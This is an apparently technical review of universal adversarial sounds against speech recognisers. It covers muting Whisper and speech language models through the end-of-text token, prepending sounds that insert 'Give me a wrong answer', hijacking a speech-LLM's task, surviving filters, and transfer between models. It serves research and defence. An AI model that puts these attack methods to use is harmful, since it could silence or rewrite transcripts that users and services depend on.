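A speech recogniser produces a transcript through a series of decisions, and in some designs one early decision can cancel all the later ones. A sound that reliably triggers this decision could ruin the transcripts of most recordings while leaving the speech itself recognisable to the network. Image classifiers make only one decision, so theories developed for images don't account for this possibility.

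The best evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who ran the same universal attacks on three recognisers with the same encoder design but different decoders. The encoder has 16 Conformer layers, which let each vector depend on the rest of the recording. The attention decoder and the RNN-T each add a recurrent network that processes the text produced so far, while the CTC model adds only an output layer. All three models learned from the same 960 hours of audiobooks.

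| Test-clean results | Attention | RNN-T | CTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, clean speech | 4.9% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Word error rate after four seconds of silence | 11.9% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Empty transcripts, additive sound | 99.4% | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| Empty transcripts, prepended sound | 99.5% | 41.2% | 1.3% |
| "thank you", additive sound | 98.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| "thank you", prepended sound | 99.9% | 35.7% | 0% |

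Every sound lasted four seconds. Lu and colleagues trained one model of each type, so chance may explain small differences, but probably not a gap between 99% and 1%.

The silence test was a control for the prepended sounds. Prepending four seconds of digital silence more than doubled the attention model's error rate but left the CTC model's unchanged. The attention model still transcribed most words correctly, so the extra time alone doesn't explain the attack. But the model's accuracy does depend on how a recording begins, even without an attack.

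### One decision that ends the transcript

An attacker can empty an attention decoder's transcript by making the end-of-sentence token score highest only at the first step. A CTC model has no such token, and its transcript is empty only if the blank scores highest at every encoder vector. The encoder in these models outputs 25 vectors per second, so a six-second recording has 150 of them. Even if a perturbation made the blank score highest at each vector with an independent probability of 99%, only 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%, of these recordings would have empty transcripts.

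Lu and colleagues plotted the attention weights during a successful additive attack on a longer recording. The weights stayed on the beginning, where the perturbation was. The decoder wrote the target, emitted the end token and skipped the rest of the speech.

The way a decoder computes its weights makes this kind of capture easy. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of a score. If the perturbed opening has p vectors, the remaining speech has s vectors, and each opening vector leads by g in score, the opening receives this share of the total weight:

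p·e^g / (p·e^g + s)

With a four-second opening and six seconds of speech, p is 100 and s is 150. The opening gets 40% of the weight if the scores are equal and 93% if its scores are 3 higher than those of the speech.

This mechanism could also make a sound universal even if the gradients of different utterances don't agree. At the first step the decoder has written nothing, so it starts from the same state for every recording. A prepended sound is also the same every time, although the speech after it can alter its encoder vectors somewhat. The attention scores at the first step therefore depend on nearly the same inputs for every utterance, and a sound that captures the attention when prepended to one sentence has a good chance of doing so with another.

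An additive sound lacks part of this advantage because it mixes with different speech each time. The loudness of the two sounds that made the attention model output empty transcripts is consistent with this. The prepended sound peaked 31 dB below the speech and the additive one only 8 dB below it, though neither search was optimized for quietness.

### Why the transducer falls in between

An RNN-T has to step through the whole recording, so an empty transcript requires a blank at every frame. With the additive sound, the success rate dropped sharply once a recording was longer than the four-second perturbation. Recordings in test-other average 6.2 seconds, so a typical one ends with about two seconds of untouched speech, which the model usually transcribes.

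The prepended sound worked about equally well on recordings of every length and left 47% of test-other transcripts empty. But it had to be loud. Lowering its peak from 3.5 dB to 18 dB below the speech cut the success rate on test-clean from 41% to 3%.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the prepended sound leads the decoder into bad internal states, so that it fails to align the text with the audio. When the transcript is empty, the recurrent state of the text network can't be the problem, because in a standard RNN-T that state changes only when the decoder outputs a non-blank symbol, so the network is still in its starting state.

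The RNN-T may fail because its text state no longer matches the audio. During training, the starting state occurs mostly with the opening of a recording. If the sound makes the model miss the first words, the starting state is paired with audio from the middle of a sentence, a combination that was rare in training. The model may then keep producing blanks. A CTC model has no text state that could become mismatched in this way. One could test this idea by forcing the RNN-T to output the correct first word after the sound and checking whether it then transcribes the rest.

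### The dispute over CTC

Lu and colleagues concluded that targeted universal attacks do not exist for CTC models. Other universal attacks on CTC have succeeded, but under quite different conditions:

| Attack on a CTC model | Goal | Length of sound | Recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Conformer | Empty transcript | 4 seconds | All lengths | 3% success |
| Lu and colleagues, Conformer | "thank you" | 4 seconds | All lengths | 0% success |
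| Neekhara and colleagues, DeepSpeech | Character error rate above 50% | About 9 seconds | 5 seconds on average | 89% success |
| Universal commands, DeepSpeech2 | A chosen command | 4 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | Over 45% success |

The length of the recordings explains much of the conflict. In both successful attacks, the sound covered all of a typical recording, so it could disturb every frame. Neekhara and colleagues also had the easier, untargeted goal.

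Length is probably not the whole explanation. The RNN-T results imply that some LibriSpeech recordings are shorter than four seconds, and "thank you" failed on the CTC model for those too. The search method may partly explain this. Lu and colleagues minimised the loss over recordings of all lengths, including many whose last seconds the sound could not reach. The loss on these recordings stays high whatever the attacker does, so including them may have directed the search towards an impossible task. The attack on DeepSpeech2 used only recordings that the sound could cover. Repeating the attack by Lu and colleagues on short recordings alone would show how much this matters.

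CTC also did worst in their untargeted test. The word error rates on test-clean and test-other were 106% and 121% for CTC, 88% and 101% for the RNN-T, and 76% and 101% for the attention model. A recording in test-other has about 18 words, and a four-second sound covers about 11 of them. Getting all 11 wrong would give an error rate of about 64%. To reach 121%, the CTC model must have added about ten words per recording, unless the damage spread well beyond the sound.

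The independence assumption in CTC seems to keep a disturbance from spreading through the text, but it also means that no decoder checks whether one word plausibly follows another. The lack of this check may be why the CTC model produced the most errors. CTC resists attacks that use a sound covering only part of the recording to replace or empty the whole transcript, but it has no general resistance to universal perturbations.

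### Muting Whisper

The best-known attack on the stopping decision comes from *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which targeted OpenAI's Whisper recogniser. Whisper's decoder starts from a few control tokens, which in the multilingual models specify the language and the task, and stops when it emits an end-of-text token. For each of eight Whisper models, Raina and colleagues computed one 0.64-second sound, limited to 2% of the maximum amplitude, that made the end-of-text token the most likely first output.

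Putting the sounds before recordings from LibriSpeech's test-other set made between 97.8% and 99.7% of transcripts come out empty, depending on the model. A random sound in the same position had no effect. Whisper's built-in check for recordings without speech never reported that speech was absent, so the sounds did not work by making Whisper classify the recordings as silent.

Raina and colleagues describe each sound as an acoustic version of the end-of-text token. The recordings on which the attack failed partly support this description. They contained much more speech than the others, averaging 75 words compared with 18 for the multilingual tiny model and 43 compared with 17 for the multilingual medium model. The sound still shortened their transcripts to an average of 11 and 25 words, respectively, mostly by deleting words rather than changing them.

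Competition for attention would explain why the attack works less well on longer speech. Whisper's encoder outputs 50 vectors per second, so a 0.64-second sound contributes 32 vectors to the formula above. If each scores 5 higher than the speech vectors, the sound gets 94% of the attention weight when it precedes six seconds of speech, but only 76% when it precedes 30 seconds. Whisper has many layers of attention, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

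Raina and colleagues also used the size of the gradient to measure how strongly the first output token depended on each part of the audio. For the medium model, the average was 3,371 for the adversarial sound and 143 for the speech when the attack succeeded, and 314 and 803 when it failed. This fits the explanation but supports it less than it seems to, because the gradient is computed for whichever token came first, so the averages for successful and failed attacks describe the sensitivity of different tokens.

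If the sound simply acted as an "end of text" token, it should work for any task. When the task was translation into English from French, German, Russian and Korean, the sound still muted the tiny model on at least 94% of recordings, but it muted the medium model on only 11% to 51%. Its effect on larger models may therefore depend on the control tokens at the start, but the spoken language changed along with the task, so either could be responsible.

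Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, repeated the attack on two small English-only models and varied the sound's position within the first second. The sound worked best at the very start, as expected if it acts on the decoder's first decision. They ran most settings only once and on few recordings, so small differences between positions mean little.

### Speech language models

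Speech language models take a written instruction along with the audio, such as "Transcribe the speech." In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025), Ma, Qian and colleagues tried to mute two of these models, Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech. A 0.64-second sound muted neither, but a 3.2-second sound muted Qwen2-Audio on practically every recording and Granite-Speech on 98.5% of them. They attribute the need for longer sounds to the models' size, but the models also differ from Whisper in design and training.

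The 98.5% figure is for greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. With beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and compares their overall scores, the same sound muted Granite-Speech on only 46% of recordings. The audio and the network did not change, so the difference must come from how the system chooses a transcript.

The beam search divided each transcript's log-probability by its length, which can favour longer transcripts. A sound can therefore make the end token the most likely first token and still fail to mute the system. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.6 at the first step and the correct first word has 0.2. Greedy decoding would stop at once. Beam search gives the empty transcript a score of ln 0.6, or −0.51. If each of the 19 tokens after the correct first word has a probability of 0.95, the full transcript scores (ln 0.2 + 19 · ln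 0.95) / 20, or −0.13, so beam search chooses it.

Other sounds changed the task the model performed instead of stopping the output. Ma and colleagues instructed Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, but prepended a sound computed to make the model transcribe the speech in English. The output was almost entirely English, with a word error rate of 6.3%, compared with 5.2% when the written instruction was to transcribe. The speech still determined nearly every word of the output, so this result doesn't fit the idea that a universal perturbation works by outweighing the speech.

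Ma and colleagues also computed sounds to mute Qwen2-Audio only for some speakers or languages. One sound muted 92% of women's recordings and 15% of men's. Another muted 71% of men's recordings and left most of the women's unmuted. The separation was cleaner for languages. One sound muted 93% of Chinese recordings and no English ones, while the least successful muted 62% of French recordings and 3% of English ones.

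A fixed sound can affect some recordings and not others because the decoder combines it with information about the speech. In the tests by speaker, output length also varied with Qwen2-Audio's estimate of the speaker's gender. The sound must therefore interact with features of the voice, much as a written instruction can apply only when a condition is met.

### Inserting a phrase or replacing the transcript

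In GhostPrefix, the broadest comparison so far, Liu and colleagues computed prepended sounds for 13 recognisers in 2026. Five use CTC. The other eight generate text token by token; six are Whisper models, and two are Meta models that use a language model as decoder. One test required the transcript to begin with "Give me a wrong answer" and then continue with what the person said.

This worked on both kinds of decoder, with success rates of 94% to nearly 100% on the CTC models and 92% to 100% on the others. Only 1% to 4% of the words in the rest of the transcript changed on the CTC models, compared with 10% to 21% on Whisper. Both results fit the independence assumption in CTC. The sound controls the symbols for its own frames, and the symbols for later frames stay almost the same.

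The attack's success also depends on the length of the sound. The CTC recogniser wav2vec 2.0 outputs about 50 symbols per second, and the phrase has 22 characters including spaces. A quarter-second sound produces too few symbols to spell the phrase, and the attack never succeeded at that length. A half-second sound produces just enough, and the attack succeeded 8% of the time on one version of the model and 90% on another. Quarter-second sounds almost never worked on Whisper either, so the number of symbols is not the only reason that very short sounds fail.

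Liu and colleagues report success at replacing the whole transcript only for the eight token-by-token models, at rates from 84% to nearly 100%. These decoders can write the target and then stop. In an untargeted test, the Whisper models had word error rates of 100% to 103%. An empty transcript has an error rate of 100%, so many of these attacks may have made the model output nothing. The two Meta models reached 151% and 181%, which requires many extra words.

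The untargeted test also shows how much a result can depend on what the search optimizes. On Whisper's large-v3-turbo model, a search that tried to make the correct transcript unlikely raised the word error rate to only 7.5%, while one that tried to change the encoder's output as much as possible raised it to 101%. The first search's low figure therefore did not mean that the model was robust, and the same caution applies to the CTC results of Lu and colleagues.

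As a defence, Liu and colleagues suggest running a CTC decoder and an attention decoder side by side and rejecting transcripts on which the two disagree. This should expose muting, because the CTC decoder would still transcribe the speech that the attention decoder skipped. It might do little against an inserted phrase, which both kinds of decoder can be made to write. They don't report testing this defence. They do report that short clicks played over the adversarial sound noticeably reduced its success, but give no figures.

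Wong and Shen found that removing frequencies above 6.5 to 7 kHz weakened an attack that muted Whisper's tiny model, but their attacker had not prepared for the filter. Liu and colleagues designed sounds to survive a range of such filters, and these still worked about 90% of the time when played through a loudspeaker. A fixed filter is therefore unlikely to be enough against an attacker who expects it.

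### What per-example attacks do with the decoder

A per-example attack can also target the stopping decision. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes noise, computed for the voiced parts of one recording, that makes the end token less likely, so a speech language model keeps generating text. The muting attacks target the same token with the opposite aim.

Per-example attacks do not need an end token or a text state to exploit. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech, which has neither, transcribe chosen phrases. Their perturbation covered the whole recording and could change the symbols wherever the target phrase required it. They found the attack easier when the original phrase was longer, whereas Whisper was harder to mute when the speech was longer. A per-example attacker can reuse parts of the speech, but a short muting sound at the start has to override it.

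A sound can also trigger a shortcut in the decoder without being universal. The sounds in Lu and colleagues' transplant test silenced the attention model on one recording but almost never on others. They overlapped the speech, so their encoder vectors probably changed with each new recording. If the shared starting state matters as much as the argument above suggests, a prepended sound computed on one recording should work on others much more often, which would be easy to test.

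Decision-boundary geometry still matters, because any change in the output means that the input has crossed a boundary. The decoder can explain why many recordings have a boundary in a similar place. With an attention decoder, every recording has a boundary beyond which the end token is chosen at the first step, and the decoder approaches it from the same starting state. Geometry alone would not predict that muting fails more often on long speech or that beam search can undo it.

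DeepSpeech, however, makes no stopping decision that an attack could exploit. Neekhara and colleagues interpret their universal perturbation as evidence of correlations between decision boundaries, and CTC decoding does not provide another explanation. Ziv and colleagues likewise obtained target phrases by attacking only an encoder. Decoding can explain why a short sound has such a large effect on an attention model, but universal perturbations also exist without this decoding effect. Decoding also does not explain why a computed sound at 2% of the maximum amplitude makes the end token so likely when random sounds do nothing.

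## What transfer between recognisers reveals

A perturbation computed on one recogniser can succeed on another only if both models share a weakness it exploits. The explanations make different predictions about which models share weaknesses, so transfer can help distinguish between these explanations.

A perturbation that exploits accidents of a single training run should not transfer, even to a second model with the same design and training data. One that exploits fragile features or sensitive directions learned from the data should transfer to other models trained on similar data, whatever their design. One that exploits a weakness in one kind of decoder should transfer only to recognisers with that kind of decoder. Local linearity alone does not determine whether a perturbation transfers, because two nearly linear models can have unrelated gradients.

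Transfer between recognisers is good evidence of a shared weakness only if the perturbation is quiet. Enough noise disrupts any recogniser, and most will transcribe a clearly audible voice saying the target phrase.

### Targeted attacks on near-identical recognisers

Adversarial images often transfer between networks, but gradient-based attacks on speech seemed not to. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) surveyed attacks on speech and speaker recognition and found that most papers had not tested for transfer. Most of those that had tested for it reported failure.

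Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause. They first tried removing or changing components of DeepSpeech, but no targeted perturbation transferred in any of these tests. They therefore built a toy recogniser with about 250,000 parameters that transcribes the spoken digits "one" to "nine". It computes MFCCs, passes them through a small recurrent network, assigns a character to each frame and merges the characters into a word.

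They trained five copies with the same data, settings and random seed. (The copies presumably still differed because calculations on graphics cards are not exactly repeatable.) For recordings that all five transcribed correctly, they computed per-example perturbations towards each of the other eight digits. An attack transferred if another copy also output the target digit, which happened 42% of the time. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time and trained five new copies:

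| Change to the toy recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolution instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

If each digit transfers independently 42% of the time, all four will transfer 0.42⁴, or 3%, of the time, which explains the last row. At the same rate per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. Two recognisers could therefore share many weaknesses and still show no transfer of whole sentences.

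The 99% transfer rate for single labels is evidence that accidents of training did not cause these small models' weaknesses, since the five copies shared nearly all of them. However, the attack penalised larger perturbations without setting a fixed limit on their size. Abdullah and colleagues do not report how loud the perturbations were, so some may have contained audible evidence for the target digit.

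The recurrent network also made a large difference in the toy recogniser, which fits Carlini and Wagner's view that recurrent layers make the output strongly nonlinear. But recurrence cannot be the only barrier to transfer in full-size models, because Abdullah and colleagues trained several recognisers without recurrent layers on LibriSpeech, and again no targeted perturbation transferred between them.

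### How much the target matters

The same perturbation can fail as a targeted attack on another recogniser and still ruin its transcript. Olivier and colleagues computed per-example perturbations for 85 LibriSpeech recordings, each with a whole sentence as its target, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB. They attacked two recognisers with self-supervised pretraining at once, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and used a third pretrained model to decide which version of each perturbation to keep. They then tested the results on twelve other models:

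| Recognisers tested | Target words produced | Word error rate, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of audiobook recordings | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on partly or wholly different recordings | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The four models in the last row output almost none of the target words, but they got most of the original words wrong. Three of them have an error rate of only 2% to 4% on clean speech. So per-example perturbations can transfer between quite different recognisers if the attacker needs only a wrong transcript.

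Olivier and colleagues ran two further experiments that varied how much of the output the attack had to control. In the first, they trained five small Conformer recognisers and computed perturbations that only had to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript. These transferred 18% of the time on average, compared with 0% for the whole-sentence attacks in earlier work. In the second, on CIFAR-10 images, the attack had to make a network output several chosen classes in a chosen order of probability, instead of one chosen class. Transfer fell from over 30% to about 10% as the number of chosen classes grew, while success on the source network stayed above 95%.

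Across the twelve models, whole sentences transferred best between models pretrained on similar recordings, which supports the idea of shared learned features. Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models with and without pretraining and confirmed that pretraining matters, but found that it was not the only factor. Pretrained models fine-tuned on just one or ten hours of transcribed speech were less accurate and made poor sources for an attack.

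### How much loudness matters

Neekhara and colleagues computed untargeted universal perturbations on DeepSpeech, then tested them on a recogniser based on WaveNet, which has a different neural network design. They again counted an attack as successful if the character error rate was above 50%.

| Average relative loudness | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet | Average character error rate on WaveNet |
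|---|---|---|---|
| −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% | 37% |
| −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% | 40% |
| −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% | 47% |
| −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% | 60% |

Universality may not explain most of the large gap between the 63% and the 0% for targeted per-example attacks. The universal attack was also untargeted, and its transfer depended heavily on loudness. Going from the second-loudest setting to the loudest did not raise success on DeepSpeech but raised it on WaveNet by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the extra volume made up for a poor match between the models.

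Some of the WaveNet recogniser's errors may occur because it tolerates noise less well than DeepSpeech, rather than because the two models share a weakness. Neekhara and colleagues compared their perturbation with random noise on DeepSpeech but report no such comparison for WaveNet, so even the 27% at the quietest setting could overstate how much the models have in common.

### Universality by itself

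The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from image recognition. Park and colleagues computed universal and per-example targeted perturbations on one ResNet-18 network, then tested them on a second ResNet-18 with a different random initialisation and on VGG16, which has a different architecture. To make the comparison fair, they counted only images on which the perturbation had fooled the original network. Universal perturbations transferred less well than per-example ones to both networks, for all ten target classes.

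They take this as evidence that universal perturbations use fewer of the fragile features that networks share, which agrees with their relabelling experiment. But their comparison doesn't control for how strongly each perturbation affects the source network. Under the same size limit, a per-example attack can push an image much further past the decision boundary than a universal one, and Abdullah and colleagues note that perturbations are less likely to transfer when the source model responds to them with low confidence. Some of the gap could therefore come from this difference in strength rather than from which features each perturbation uses.

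For speech, Xie and colleagues provide the nearest comparison. Besides the universal sound and the per-example baseline, they built an attack for live speech. A generator network receives the first seconds of an utterance and a language model's guess at the next words, then produces a perturbation for the same three-second window. They computed both this input-specific attack and the universal sound on wav2vec 2.0 and tested them on two other recognisers, with the same loudness limit and the same twelve timing settings as in their main tests. The average word error rates were:

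| Perturbation | wav2vec 2.0 (source) | HuBERT | Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | about 2% | about 4% |
| Universal | 13.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Input-specific | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.4% |

The input-specific attack caused more errors than the universal sound on HuBERT, but it was also much stronger on wav2vec 2.0. After subtracting the errors on clean speech, the universal sound was about 57% as effective on HuBERT as on wav2vec 2.0, and the input-specific attack about 48%. By this measure, universality did not reduce transfer and may have slightly improved it, the opposite of the result for images.

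The difference between 57% and 48% is too small to support a strong conclusion, and universality is not the only difference between the two attacks. The generator never receives the speech in the window it attacks, so its perturbations are less tailored than ordinary per-example ones. One network also produces all of them, so perturbations for different utterances may have much in common. Transfer results for the per-example baseline would have made a cleaner comparison, but Xie and colleagues report none.

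### Between CTC and token-by-token recognisers

The failure on Whisper-small appears to support the decoder account. The source model and HuBERT both use CTC, while Whisper has an attention decoder. Xie and colleagues tried four variants of their attacks, computed on wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, and none raised Whisper's average word error rate by much more than half a percentage point. They conclude that the victim model's architecture prevents transfer.

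Any of several other differences might explain the result as well as the decoder does, though. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both take the raw waveform as input, had self-supervised pretraining and learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech. Whisper takes a logarithmic spectrogram and learned from a much larger and more varied collection of transcribed speech. It also processes up to 30 seconds at a time, so clean speech on either side of the three-second window could help it recover.

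A CTC decoder is also neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer. One of the four recognisers that resisted the target sentences of Olivier and colleagues uses CTC but had no self-supervised pretraining. Another of the four, Speech2Text, generates its transcript token by token instead of using CTC, yet perturbations computed on CTC models raised its word error rate from 3.5% to 63%. Those perturbations covered the whole recording, which may be why they did much more harm than the ones Xie and colleagues tested on Whisper.

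Universal perturbations can also transfer between the two kinds of decoder. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, designed AudioShield to protect phone calls from automatic transcription by eavesdroppers. They computed all their perturbations on DeepSpeech2, a CTC model, and counted a character error rate of at least 50% as success. On Whisper-large-v3, AudioShield succeeded on 85% of recordings, compared with 24% for the untargeted method of Neekhara and colleagues and 66% for the method behind the universal commands for DeepSpeech2. On two recognisers that include a large language model, the three methods had success rates between 39% and 80%.

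AudioShield is universal in a different sense from the two older methods, which add the same sound to every recording. It encodes the speech as a sequence of vectors, adds one fixed perturbation to them and synthesises new audio from the result. The waveform therefore changes differently for each utterance, and the synthesis may cause some errors by itself, so the 85% does not show that one quiet sound transfers well. Jin and colleagues describe the older methods as needing large perturbations that leave excessive noise in the recording.

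Loudness is an even greater problem in *DUAP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a perturbation that disrupts a recogniser's transcript and also makes speaker recognition systems identify the wrong person. It was computed on Whisper-small and succeeded on all 150 test recordings against both Whisper-small and DeepSpeech2. But its signal-to-noise ratio was −7 dB, so it had about five times the energy of the speech. In the same tests, the method behind the universal commands also succeeded on every recording, using a perturbation with about 150 times the energy of the speech. Ordinary noise might well do the same at these levels, so perfect transfer is weak evidence of shared features.

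The results in *CommanderUAP* suggest the same, since its targeted universal sounds worked on recognisers other than their source only after the attackers allowed the sounds to be more audible. The earlier studies of targeted universal attacks that the paper reviews did not test transfer.

### An experiment that would isolate universality

Researchers could repeat Park and colleagues' comparison on speech with better controls. They would compute untargeted universal and per-example perturbations on the same source recogniser, covering whole recordings, with the same loss and the same energy relative to the speech. For each utterance, the per-example search would stop once it caused the same character error rate on the source recogniser as the universal perturbation does. With energy and source error rate matched, a difference on a second recogniser would be much easier to attribute to universality.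 Researchers would also test random noise with the same energy and spectrum to measure how many errors noise alone causes.

Which explanation a transfer test checks would depend on how the second recogniser differs from the first. A copy that differs only in its random seed would show whether a perturbation depends on accidents of training. The three recognisers of Lu and colleagues share an encoder design and training data, so comparing them would test the role of the decoder. A further model with the same design but trained on different recordings would test the role of the data. Changing the recordings should reduce transfer more than changing the decoder if universal perturbations exploit features learned from speech, and less if they exploit how a decoder ends a transcript, as the muting sounds for Whisper appear to.
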